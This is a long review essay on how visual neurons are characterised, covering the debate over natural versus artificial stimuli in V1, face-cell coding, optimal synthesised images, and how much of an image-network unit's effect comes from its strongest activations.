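In *In praise of artifice*, Rust and Movshon reject the beliefs that forty years of research had missed important aspects of V1's behaviour and that simple stimuli were to blame. They think these two beliefs motivated the turn to natural images. They agree with Olshausen and Field that a good model should predict responses to natural scenes, but they interpret the low scores differently.

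They point out that the techniques behind those scores always assume a model, usually a version of the old standard model without the gain controls, adaptation and surround suppression that experiments with gratings had already revealed. The model also generates spikes by a Poisson process, which is inaccurate at high firing rates in the 10 to 50 millisecond bins that modellers use. Natural scenes engage nearly all of these mechanisms at once. The low score therefore confirms that the old model is incomplete, which was already known, but it cannot show that V1 contains unknown mechanisms.

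Their other argument concerns the correlations in natural images, where neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. Suppose that two pixels, A and B, have a correlation of 0.9 and that a cell responds only to A. An experimenter who correlates the spikes with each pixel will get 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so B looks almost as important as A. If the cell is linear, the experimenter can undo this by multiplying by the inverse of the correlation matrix:

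weight of A = 5.26 × 1 − 4.74 × 0.9 = 1,

weight of B = −4.74 × 1 + 5.26 × 0.9 = 0.

The correction works perfectly here, but it magnifies any errors in the measurements. If noise raises the measured value for B from 0.9 to 0.95, the weights become 0.76 for A and 0.26 for B, even though the cell ignores B. Real images have hundreds of pixels, many with much stronger correlations. David and Gallant limited the problem by discarding the components of the image in which noise would dominate, which also removed some real detail. For a cell with an unknown nonlinearity, there is no general formula for the correction, so experimenters have to assume something about the mechanism they are trying to discover.

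Rust and Movshon then imagine that someone fits the complete new model and it still fails to predict responses to natural scenes. The failure would show that something is missing but not what it is. To find out, physiologists would have to design artificial stimuli that test specific hypotheses. Rust and Movshon allow one exception for higher visual areas where nobody knows what drives the cells, because natural images may be the only way to start there.

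They apply the same scepticism to theories such as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, which derive receptive fields from the statistics of natural images. Such a theory has to assume what the brain is optimising. Reducing redundancy, maximising sparseness and maximising independence lead to different predictions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, the brain optimises for.

The weak point in their argument is their claim that no experiment has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new standard model fails to capture. No experiment could have shown such a failure in 2005, because nobody could yet fit the whole model to a single cell. They show that the low scores are compatible with a nearly complete understanding of V1's mechanisms, but not that the understanding is nearly complete.

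### The case for natural stimuli

In *A natural approach to studying vision*, published in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience* as Rust and Movshon's paper, Felsen and Dan (2005) take the opposite position. They argue that natural stimuli are vital for understanding sensory processing because the aim is to explain how neural circuits process what an animal encounters in its environment. This requires knowing about natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them, and simple stimuli provide neither directly.

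The experiment that Felsen and Dan had just published with two colleagues is a useful test of the disagreement. Using photographs, the researchers first found an increase in complex cells' sensitivity that the usual model did not predict. The photographs alone could not show which property of natural images caused the increase, so they tested artificial images that had one natural property at a time and identified the cause as the alignment that produces edges. They therefore used both methods, in roughly the order that Rust and Movshon recommend for higher visual areas but not for V1.

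Later work suggests that natural images are better for building models than Rust and Movshon expected. *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells* (Almasi, Meffin and colleagues, 2020) fitted the same kind of multi-filter model to cells in cat V1 using either random noise or natural scenes with the same overall contrast. Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters per cell. This was because particular features reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than they ever do in noise, not because the cells fired more to natural scenes, and the analysis will not find a filter that noise hardly excites, however long the recording.

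In area 18, another early visual area of the cat, models fitted to natural images predicted responses to other complex stimuli most reliably, and they predicted the cells' tuning to gratings well. White noise often drove the cells too weakly to give a clear estimate. These results are evidence against a general rule that models should come from artificial stimuli. They do not refute Rust and Movshon's point about mechanism, because a set of filters that predicts well may still combine several mechanisms that an experimenter could separate only with controlled stimuli.

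A cell's tuning to gratings is also related to its response to natural scenes, according to Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) in *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*. (This is Greg Field, not David Field.) They analysed the Allen Institute's electrode recordings from V1 and five higher visual areas in mice. Using only the responses to gratings, they arranged the cells so that neighbours had similar selectivity and timing. They then compared each cell's responses to 118 photographs and 120 gratings, and found that the cells that preferred photographs lay together.

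Cells that preferred very wide or very narrow stripes tended to respond more to photographs than to gratings, while cells that preferred intermediate spacings tended to respond more to gratings. This relation was stronger than chance in five of the six areas. In V1, cells in layers 2/3 and 4 tended to respond more to photographs and those in layer 6 to gratings, though cells within each layer varied widely.

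This shows that a cell's preferred grating gives some information about how strongly the cell responds to natural scenes on average, but not about which photographs excite it. The comparison also favours gratings. The 120 gratings cover the useful range of orientations and spacings, so one is probably close to each cell's best grating. The 118 photographs are a tiny sample of possible scenes, and whether one excites a cell depends on what happens to fall on its receptive field.

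### What deep networks can predict

The 40% benchmark stood for several years, and the best-known improvement came from deep convolutional networks, which pass an image through several layers of filters. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) used them to predict the spikes of 166 V1 neurons in awake macaques, which saw thousands of photographs and synthetic textures for 60 milliseconds each. They trained one network directly on the neurons' responses. They also took a network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs and fitted each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the units in one of its middle layers.

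Both network approaches predicted about half of the explainable variance. A model with a single linear filter for each cell predicted roughly a sixth, and a bank of Gabor filters, which included versions of simple and complex cells, predicted about 45%. Both sides of the old dispute can find support in these results. The networks did only slightly better than the Gabor bank, which suggests that the standard ingredients account for most of what anybody can currently predict about responses to briefly flashed images. But even the best models left about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

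A network trained to recognise objects also gives some support to Olshausen's view that theories of V1 should start from the problem that vision has to solve. The network was trained without any information about V1, yet its features predicted the responses of V1 cells as well as features that Cadena's group had fitted to the cells themselves. However, many of the network's features are several steps removed from the image, and a weighted sum of hundreds of them is not a short description of what a neuron does. Carandini and colleagues had asked for models that are both accurate and compact, and the networks are more accurate but less compact than earlier models.

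Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of visual cortex from multiple mice watching natural videos. They call it a foundation model, meaning one that learns from a large pool of data and then needs only a little more to adapt to a new case, here a new mouse. The model also predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli, including noise patterns and fields of dots moving in one direction.

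This reverses the route that Rust and Movshon recommended, which runs from artificial stimuli to natural ones. Their doubts about natural images were well founded when a model had a few thousand weights and a few minutes of data per cell. Pooling data across many thousands of cells lets a model learn the nonlinearities that they feared the modeller would have to assume. But the model is still a network of many layers and does not explicitly describe V1's mechanisms. Physiologists can experiment on it as they would on an animal, but faster. Karantzas and colleagues did this with their digital twins.

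### Movement and the meaning of noise

When researchers calculate explainable variance, they count everything that does not repeat with the stimulus as noise. In mice, some of this noise may be predictable from the animal's behaviour. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice, and found that activity without any stimulus was partly related to what the mouse was doing, such as running or moving its face and whiskers. The response to a stimulus added to this activity without replacing it. Simon Musall and colleagues (2019) found that in mice making decisions about sights or sounds, the animals' movements, many of which the task did not require, accounted for more of the trial-to-trial variation in neural activity than the task did.

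If the same were true of primates, the 85% estimate would have left out a major influence on V1. Bharath Talluri and colleagues (2023) tested this by filming the faces and bodies of macaques while recording from V1 and two neighbouring areas. The cells' activity was associated with the animals' movements, but largely because movement shifted the image on the retina. After the researchers accounted for the change in visual input, little effect of movement remained.

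In macaque recordings, small eye movements may cause part of what modellers call noise. David and Gallant stopped a trial if the monkey's gaze moved more than 0.35 degrees from the target, but smaller movements still changed which part of the picture fell on a small receptive field. This variation does not repeat from one showing to the next, so it counts as noise even though the cell is responding to its visual input as usual. A model given the eye's true position could in principle predict more than the "explainable" variance. In mice, a model can do this by including behaviour, which Wang's model takes into account.

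### The share explained in each species

| Species | Images | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | natural-vision movies | linear filter, David and Gallant | 21% of explainable variance |
| Macaque | natural-vision movies | Fourier power, David and Gallant | 40% of explainable variance |
| Macaque | photographs and textures, flashed | deep networks, Cadena and colleagues | about 50% of explainable variance |
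| Ferret | photographs, flashed | linear filter, Tolhurst and colleagues | correlation of 0.73 for the best cell |
| Cat | natural images | two-filter model of complex cells | below the noise limit for most cells |
| Mouse | natural videos | foundation model, Wang and colleagues | scored by correlation relative to the noise limit |

Only the macaque results are on the same scale, and even they used different stimuli. Briefly flashing the stimulus removes most of the timing problem that lowered David and Gallant's scores, so the rise from 40% to 50% over fourteen years does not measure progress on the same task. The cat result comes from Yang Dan's section of the Carandini review, where the complex-cell model predicts responses far less well than the cells' repeatability allows.

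Wang's group measured accuracy with a normalised correlation, which is the correlation between prediction and response divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. Its square is roughly the share of explainable variance that the model captures, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about 49%. The mouse recordings also use calcium imaging, which smooths the response over time and changes how much of it counts as explainable. A higher score in mice than in macaques would therefore not show that physiologists understand mouse V1 better. In 2005, Carandini and colleagues listed differences in stimuli, timescales and measures of quality as the obstacles to comparing models, and all three still apply.

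## Neurons with the same preferred stimulus and different functions

A model that predicted a V1 cell's response to every possible image would completely describe the cell's selectivity, but not how its spikes affect the cells that receive them. Two pairs of hypothetical cells illustrate the difference.

Suppose cells A and B both fire 50 spikes per second for a vertical bar, and no image drives either of them harder. A fires 20 for a leaf and 5 for a pebble, while B fires 5 for a leaf and 20 for a pebble. An experimenter searching for the preferred stimulus would label both cells "vertical bar". If the animal sees leaves and pebbles equally often and a vertical bar once in a thousand images, each cell averages about 12.5 spikes per second, and only 0.4% of its spikes come from the bar.

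A and B differ in selectivity but carry the same amount of information about leaves and pebbles. Twenty spikes in one second favour a leaf by more than 300,000 to one if they come from A, and a pebble by the same odds if they come from B. Their effect depends on the receiving cell. A cell that adds A and B gets 25 for a leaf, 25 for a pebble and 100 for a bar, so the label "vertical bar" is right for this cell. A cell that subtracts B from A gets 15 for a leaf, −15 for a pebble and zero for a bar, so its inputs' preferred stimulus has no effect on it.

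Cells C and D respond identically to every image, but C projects to cells that guide eye movements and D to cells that estimate depth. They have the same selectivity and their firing carries the same information, so they differ only in their effects. A researcher could not tell them apart by recording their responses to images, however long the recording.

A defender of reading neurons by their preferred stimulus can reply that such pairs are possible but rare, because cells that prefer the same stimulus usually respond alike to everything else. Physiologists have tested this empirical claim most thoroughly on face cells.

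### Face cells and objects that are not faces

Face cells lie in clusters, called face patches, in the inferior temporal cortex of the macaque. They also respond weakly to many other objects, and physiologists long treated those responses as unimportant. Kasper Vinken and colleagues (2023) recorded from cells in and around the face patches while monkeys viewed faces and hundreds of other objects. Each cell's responses to the non-face objects were graded and predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The researchers concluded that these cells are better described by a direction in a general space of object features than by their most effective stimulus.

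In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), human viewers gave low "faceness" ratings to images evolved to drive face cells strongly. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* used 100 photographs of objects in which people see a face by accident, such as a house whose windows look like eyes, and 100 matched photographs of the same kinds of object without the illusion. As the title indicates, the cells depended more on the parts of the object than on whether those parts were arranged like a face.

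Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, examined the question over time, with a result that complicates Vinken's. They recorded from face patches in three macaques that looked at well over a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. To describe the images, they passed them through AlexNet, an artificial network that classifies photographs of objects, and reduced its activations to 60 numbers per image. They then modelled each cell's response as

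r = *c·f*,

where *f* is the image's list of 60 numbers and *c* is the cell's list of weights, its preferred axis. Moving an image along the axis raises the response, and moving it at right angles to the axis changes nothing. The model is linear, like the simple cell's filter, but its inputs are complicated features instead of pixels.

Shi and colleagues estimated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. If a cell has a single preferred axis, the two estimates should agree. In the recording they describe most fully, 151 cells gave usable estimates of both. On a map of the two main dimensions, nearly all the object axes pointed towards the corner where faces lie, with a standard deviation of 37 degrees. The face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions, with a standard deviation of 82 degrees. Neither axis explained any of the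 variance in a cell's responses to the other category. One cell had opposite axes, firing more for objects that resembled a face but, among faces, more for those furthest from the typical face.

These cells are similar to A and B. Their preferred stimuli make them all face cells, and their responses to objects confirm the label, as Vinken found. But neither the label nor a cell's weak responses to objects predict which faces that cell favours.

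Timing explains much of the mismatch. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis matched the object axis. It then changed across the whole population in less than 20 milliseconds, and 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning in the two main dimensions. Objects caused no such change. An experimenter who averages a cell's spikes over the whole response, as most searches for a preferred stimulus do, mixes the two codes.

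The strength of firing did not determine whether the axes switched. Photographs of animal bodies with the heads hidden made the cells fire more strongly than some faces did, but did not cause the switch. Some degraded faces caused it even though the cells fired weakly. Shi and colleagues think that connections within the face patch cause the switch. It came later in a patch further along the pathway, so feedback from that patch could not have caused the earlier switch.

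They also tried to reconstruct each face from the cells' responses. Early responses gave better reconstructions with few cells, and later responses did with more cells. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on later ones, and one trained on later responses failed on early ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face and then help to distinguish it from other faces. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the work, doubts that this is the only explanation, since the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the monkeys only had to keep looking at the screen. It shows what an observer could decode from the cells, but not what information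 the monkeys used.

The best evidence about the cells' effect on perception favours the old label. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical stimulation of face patches distorted the perception of faces but not of other objects. Stimulation activates many cells at once, so these experiments support the label for the patch more than for any single cell. The results also suggest that the weak responses to objects, although they carry information, may contribute little to how the animal sees them.

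### Cells that signal in both directions

Face cells and the imaginary cells A and B each have a preferred stimulus and respond less strongly to others. Some cells also have a specific stimulus that evokes their weakest response. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues found such cells using digital twins of macaque V1 and V4, and also studied three visual areas of the mouse.

A raised baseline makes this possible. The baseline is the rate at which the cell fires when nothing in the image excites or suppresses it. Suppose that a cell fires an average of 10 spikes in half a second at baseline, 25 for its most exciting image and 1 for its least exciting image. If the counts are Poisson, 25 spikes favour the most exciting image over the baseline by about 2,700 to one. A single spike favours the least exciting image over the baseline by about 800 to one, so a drop in firing is nearly as good a signal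 as a rise.

If the baseline is instead half a spike, a suppressing image can reduce the average count only from 0.5 to zero, and an observer who counts no spikes has odds of less than two to one in favour of suppression. A cell without a baseline can signal only by increasing its firing, so its preferred stimulus at least identifies the only end of its range that gives clear information.

The most exciting image gives only half of the description of a cell with a high baseline firing rate. Two cells could share the same most exciting image but be suppressed by different stimuli. One might fire less for fine texture and the other for smooth curves, so a receiving cell would get different signals from them whenever a scene contained either. Barlow's rule that faster firing means greater confidence in the trigger feature still applies at high firing rates, but at low rates, slower firing means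 greater confidence that something else is present, which is different from confidence that the trigger feature is absent.

A reviewer of Franke and colleagues' paper objected that it remains unclear what these suppressing features are and how they arise. Normalisation is one possible explanation, because an image that excites the neighbouring cells strongly and the cell itself weakly will lower the cell's firing rate. The least exciting image would then reflect the neighbours' preferences more than the cell's own. It could still help predict the cell's response, but the idea that the cell signals two features would be weaker. Sampling is also a problem, because experimenters who find cells by their spikes are most likely to find those with steady background firing.

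### Curvature from shading

Cells C and D, which differ only in where their spikes go, have a well-known counterpart in an artificial network. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network that computed a surface's curvature from an image of its shading. The surfaces were elliptic paraboloids, smooth domes and bowls that curve most along one direction and least along the direction at right angles to it. *Neural network model of visual cortex for determining surface curvature* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1990) gives the target output as the amounts of curvature along these two directions and their orientation, whatever the direction of the light.

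The network had an input layer, which received the image, a layer of hidden units, and an output layer, which represented the curvatures. Lehky and Sejnowski did not design the hidden units. They used back-propagation, a learning procedure that goes through the same steps many times:

1. Show the network an image and calculate its output.
2. Compare the output with the surface's true curvatures.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error.
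4. Change every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

After training, they mapped the hidden units' receptive fields as a physiologist would map a cell's. Many looked like those of V1 cells, with elongated excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side. Hubel and Wiesel's successors would have called them bar and edge detectors. Yet the images contained smooth shading, and the network's task did not involve finding bars or edges.

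A little geometry explains how an edge-like filter can serve this purpose. Take a matte ridge with height −½κx², where κ is its curvature and *x* is the distance from the top, and let light come from the left at an angle θ from overhead. Brightness depends on the angle between the light and the surface, which gives

B(x) = (cos θ − κx sin θ) / √(1 + κ²x²).

With κ = 0.4 and θ = 30 degrees, the brightness is 0.95 half a unit to the left of the top, 0.87 at the top, and 0.75 half a unit to the right. An edge-like filter that subtracts the right side from the left gives 0.20, which is close to κ sin θ. A bar-like filter that subtracts the average of the two sides from the centre gives about 0.017, which is close to κ² cos θ / 8. Both outputs measure curvature, though the picture contains no edge or bar.

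Neither filter's output is enough on its own to tell a ridge from a hollow. The edge-like filter gives −0.20 for a hollow lit from the left, but also for a ridge lit from the right, and its output changes whenever the light moves. The bar-like filter gives the same value for the ridge and the hollow. The network has to combine many such outputs, and a hidden unit's contribution depends on its connections to the output layer.

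Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. Suppose two hidden units have the same edge-like filter, but one connects strongly to outputs for the surface's orientation and the other to outputs for the amount of curvature. The two units would respond identically to any image. Only their outgoing connections would show that one helps determine which way the surface is turned and the other how sharply it bends.

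Lehky and Sejnowski's network shows that a unit with a V1-like receptive field can help solve a problem that its preferred stimulus does not suggest, but it is not evidence that V1 computes curvature from shading. V1 also sends output to many later areas, so a single cell may contribute to judgements of shape, motion and outline at once. This makes a cell's function harder to determine than that of a unit in their network, which was trained on only one task.

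Olshausen and Field's sparse coding also produced edge-like features, though its goal was to reconstruct photographs rather than estimate curvature. If such different goals produce similar filters, the shape of the filter cannot identify the goal. The receptive field still rules out many functions, since a unit tuned to vertical stripes can't signal horizontal ones, but the projective field is needed to choose among those that remain.

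In an artificial network, a researcher can read all of a unit's outgoing connections, or switch the unit off and measure the result. In the cortex, it is far harder to trace one cell's connections to all its targets and then find out what those targets do, which partly explains why physiologists have relied on receptive fields.

### Optimal images confirmed in the animal

The strongest evidence for the preferred stimulus comes from Edgar Walker and colleagues (2019), who synthesised it without guessing its form in advance and then tested it on the same neurons. They imaged more than 2,000 excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 in each of five awake mice. Each mouse saw 5,000 natural images for half a second each, and another 100 ten times each. Overnight, the researchers trained a deep network to predict the responses, correcting for eye position, pupil size and running. The network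 reached 77.8% of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed.

For each of 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers synthesised the most exciting image by activation maximisation on the trained network. Different random starting images led to the same result. Over the following days, they showed these images, adjusted to the same average brightness and contrast, to the living neurons.

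The images were not the striped patches that the standard model of V1 implies. They contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots and curved strokes. The researchers compared them with several rivals:

| Rival image | Neurons tested | Most exciting image gave the stronger response | Significantly stronger | Rival significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
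| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cut to the same size and shape | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same natural image, uncut | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

This approach answers the complaint that a preferred stimulus reflects only what the experimenter happened to try. The search covered images that nobody would have thought to draw, and recordings from the animal confirmed the prediction. The best match among 5,000 natural images often looked strikingly similar to the optimum, so the optimum was not just an artificial pattern. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* extends the approach to more than 1,200 neurons in macaque V4 and also tests the synthesised images in the living animal. These images included textures, shapes and some patterns resembling eyes.

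Walker's group chose neurons that responded reliably and that both the network and a simpler linear model predicted reasonably well, so the result may not hold for other neurons. The predictions for these neurons had an average correlation of 0.68 with single responses to the synthesised images. Much of that agreement could come from the peak. If one of 150 images drives a neuron to its maximum, the other 149 leave it at baseline, and the responses scatter with a standard deviation of a tenth of the maximum, a model that only picked out the one effective image would have a correlation of 0.63. The tests with synthesised images are therefore good evidence that the model is accurate near the peak, but weaker evidence about how it ranks images far below it. The test on natural images covers that lower range better.

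On average, only 80 of 5,000 natural images (1.6%) gave a predicted response more than half as strong as the response to the most exciting image, and only two (0.04%) gave one more than three-quarters as strong. When Walker and colleagues used the most exciting image as a linear filter, it predicted the neurons' activity less well than the linear receptive field did, even though the receptive field drove the neurons less strongly.

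That result sounds contradictory, but a toy cell can reproduce it. Let the response depend on two features of the image, *x* and *y*, as

r = x + 4xy.

Among images of length one, the response peaks at 2.7, when *x* is about 0.76 and *y* about 0.65. An image with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 gives only 1, so the second feature matters a great deal at the peak. It matters little for ordinary images, which are weaker. If *x* and *y* vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product 4*xy* is usually small and the response mostly follows *x*. A filter that measures only *x* then explains 86% of the variance in the response, and a filter shaped like the optimum explains 50%.

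An experimenter who knew only the optimum would correctly name the image that drives this cell hardest but would overestimate the role of *y* in its everyday firing. Walker's group avoided that error because they had the full network and could calculate the response to any other image. But the network included no cells downstream of the recorded neurons, so two neurons with the same most exciting image and the same predicted response to every photograph would have been identical in it, even if one fed an area that tracks motion and the other an area that recognises objects.

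## How much of an image-network unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

Unlike Walker's model of mouse V1, a network that classifies photographs contains every step between the image and the answer, so a researcher can switch off one unit and see which answers change. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) used this method to measure how much of each unit's effect came from the images that activate it most.

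Several of the critics' premises do not apply to an image network. Researchers can record every unit, including the nearly silent ones that an electrode might miss. The same image always produces the same activation, so there is no noise to average away. The response to any image can be computed exactly from the network's weights, so no part of it is unexplained in the sense of Olshausen and Field's 85%. Strong activations may still be rare, though, and what a unit does at moderate activations remains an open question.

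### Selection without an electrode

Sampling bias also arises when researchers choose which units to show. Papers often illustrate a method with its most interpretable units, which is like publishing only the cells that responded to a bar. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) show such units in *CLIP-Dissect*, but they also checked 50 random units in each of five layers of two networks. Their method uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to label each unit with the word that best fits the images that activate it. Two evaluators compared each label with the unit's ten most activating images and gave it 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The average was 0.655. Because the evaluators saw only those ten images, the score measures how well the labels describe the units' strongest activations.

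The probe dataset, the set of images a researcher runs through the network, also affects the label. The units in a classifier's last layer provide a test because each one stands for a known class. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same units using different probe datasets, with each label drawn from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its labels were correct for 95% of the units with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with Broden (a dataset of scenes and textures), and 46.2% with the small pictures of CIFAR-100.

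Even the ranking of images depends on whether a unit's response is measured by its maximum or its mean activation. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a unit is a channel, which applies one filter at many positions in the image and so produces a map of activations. Suppose the map has 49 positions. An image that activates one position at 10 and the rest at zero has a maximum of 10 and a mean of about 0.2. An image that activates every position at 1 has a maximum and mean of 1. The first image therefore ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean.

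Artificial networks have silent units too. Oikarinen and Weng counted a unit as dead if its activation never reached 0.01 on any probe image. In the second-to-last layer of two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, 5% and 7% of units were dead. In a third, every unit in that layer was dead. A physiologist who finds a silent cell cannot tell whether it is useless or has not been shown the right stimulus. Oikarinen and Weng were able to delete the third network's entire last block, and its accuracy did not change.

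### Top Impact

Oikarinen and Weng took ResNet-50 and replaced the activation of one channel at a time with zero. They then compared the network's answers with and without the channel on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images. For an image *x*, the impact of the channel is

I(x) = ½ (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)).

For each image, ΔAcc is based on a score of 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. This score is divided by the number of images the intact network gets right, so a positive ΔAcc means that the channel helps. ΔL is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the network's total loss. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class.

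Next, they ranked the images by how strongly each activates the channel. Top Impact is the share of the channel's total effect that comes from the top fraction β of the ranking:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the average TI(β) for the first layer, for the last of the network's four main stages, and for all channels. For comparison, the final column uses the formula *p*(1 − ln *p*) to give the share of spikes that a neuron with exponentially distributed firing rates would produce in the same fraction of moments, counting those with the highest rates.

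| Strongest images | Number of images | First layer | Last stage | All channels | Spikes of an exponential neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 85% |

Researchers who label units usually look only at the images that activate each unit most. MILAN, a method that trains a network to write captions for units, uses the top 15, which account for 0.26% of a channel's effect on average. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that understanding most of a channel's effect requires looking at a large fraction of its inputs.

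The strongest images still count for far more than their number. The top 0.03% have 8.6 times the effect of an equal number of average images, the top 0.2% have 7.6 times, and the top 2% have 5.1 times. Splitting the ranking into separate bands shows where the effect lies:

| Band of images | Share of images | Share of effect | Effect per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
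| 0.2% to 2% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 2% to 10% | 8% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 40% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 |

The average channel closely matches the exponential neuron up to the top 10%, as one would expect if a channel's activations followed an exponential distribution and its effect grew in proportion to its activation. The match may be partly luck, because the average mixes stages that behave differently. The top 2% of images account for only 1.4 times their proportional share of the effect in the first layer, where filters respond to simple patterns such as colours, but 6.8 times their share in the last stage. The overall average counts each channel once, and more than half of the channels are in the last stage, so it mostly describes the later part of the network.

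### What the absolute values hide

Top Impact adds up the sizes of the changes, regardless of sign. For example, a channel might improve the answer by 1 unit on each of its top 1,000 images and shift it by 0.18 units in a random direction on each of the other 49,000. The top images would then contribute 1,000 of a total of 9,820, or 10.2%, the same as the real average for the top 2%. But the small changes would largely cancel, typically summing to within about 40 units of zero, so nearly all of the channel's net contribution to the network's performance would come from the top 2%.

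Whether that matters depends on what "function" means. A change that helps one image and hurts another has two real effects on the network's output, and a researcher who wants to predict individual answers needs to know both. A researcher asking why training produced the channel would care more about the net contribution. Top Impact cannot distinguish the imaginary channel from one that makes useful contributions across its whole range.

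The loss also gives little weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Suppose that a channel adds 0.7 to the log-odds of the correct class. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.99, removing the channel lowers the probability to 0.98 and raises the loss by 0.01. If the probability is 0.5, removing the channel lowers it to 0.33 and raises the loss by 0.41. The measured effect is about 40 times larger in the second case, although the channel contributes the same amount to the log-odds in both. The images that most strongly activate a ski channel may well be unmistakable photographs of skiing. Other channels probably respond to those photographs too, so one channel can be removed without changing the network's answer. Both effects would make the strongest activations look less important than they are.

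Setting the channel to zero could also distort the measure. Later layers were trained on the channel's usual activations, so zero may be an unusual input for them even when the image contains nothing of interest. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this. For an exponential channel whose effect is proportional to the change in its activation, the top 2% of images would then account for 10.6% of the effect instead of 9.8%, and the top 10% would account for 31% instead of 33%. On these assumptions, choosing the average over zero hardly affects the result.

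### What units respond to below the peak

A label based on a unit's strongest activations also describes its moderate ones if those come from weaker versions of the same thing. Unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 is the clearest case where such a label fails. Its strongest activations come from snow and skiing and its lower ones from dog-like animals, so labels based on its top images miss the dogs altogether. Unit 140 responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

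Oikarinen and Weng found these patterns by dividing each unit's activation range into eight equal steps and plotting which classes the images in each step came from. ImageNet has well over 100 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so roughly one image in eight shows a dog. Dogs will therefore be common at low activations of almost any unit, and they count as a second role for the unit only if they make up much more than an eighth of the images there.

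The range check in CLIP-Dissect needs similar caution. Oikarinen and Weng took the units they rated most interpretable and sampled from the 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images that activated each unit most. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well. At 1% and 5%, many of the images were only loosely related to the label, except for units that respond to simple properties such as colour. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images of each class, or 0.1% of the total, so at least 90% of even a perfect lobster detector's top 1% would show something else. Oikarinen and Weng say they expected this drop for complex concepts. The check shows that a label covers few of the images in a unit's range, but not that the unit treats the others as a second concept.

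La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for a separate description of each range. They worked mainly with ResNet-18, a smaller network, trained to recognise scenes. For each unit:

1. They sorted all the non-zero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest.
2. They found which parts of the images produced the activations in each cluster.
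3. They compared those parts with regions that people had labelled, and searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", that overlapped with them best.

For 93% of units, the cluster of lowest activations got a label such as "black OR blue OR grey". The proportion fell to 37% in the next cluster and 1% or less in the top three. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every cluster, so they treat these labels as what the search returns when the activations mean nothing in particular, and call such activation ranges unspecialised.

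Above that level, some units became more specific as activation rose. Unit 455 responded to streets throughout, but in increasingly narrow contexts. Others responded to unrelated things in different ranges, such as unit 368, whose ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had put the figure at 31%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and a unit is more likely to be counted as inconsistent when five descriptions have to agree instead of one.

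They also tested whether the network uses each range, by blanking out the activations in it and counting how many predictions changed:

| Activations removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest cluster | 9.7% |
| Second cluster | 12.9% |
| Third cluster | 12.3% |
| Fourth cluster | 11.6% |
| Highest cluster | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% of activations only | 12.9% |

La Rosa and colleagues infer that the full range of activations affects the decision, and the first five rows support them. Removing even the lowest cluster, which had no usable description for most units, changed nearly a tenth of the predictions. The last row, however, supports focusing on the strongest activations. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations, which lie inside the highest cluster, changed almost as many predictions as removing that whole cluster, and as many as removing the second cluster. Each of these few activations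 must therefore matter much more than the average one.

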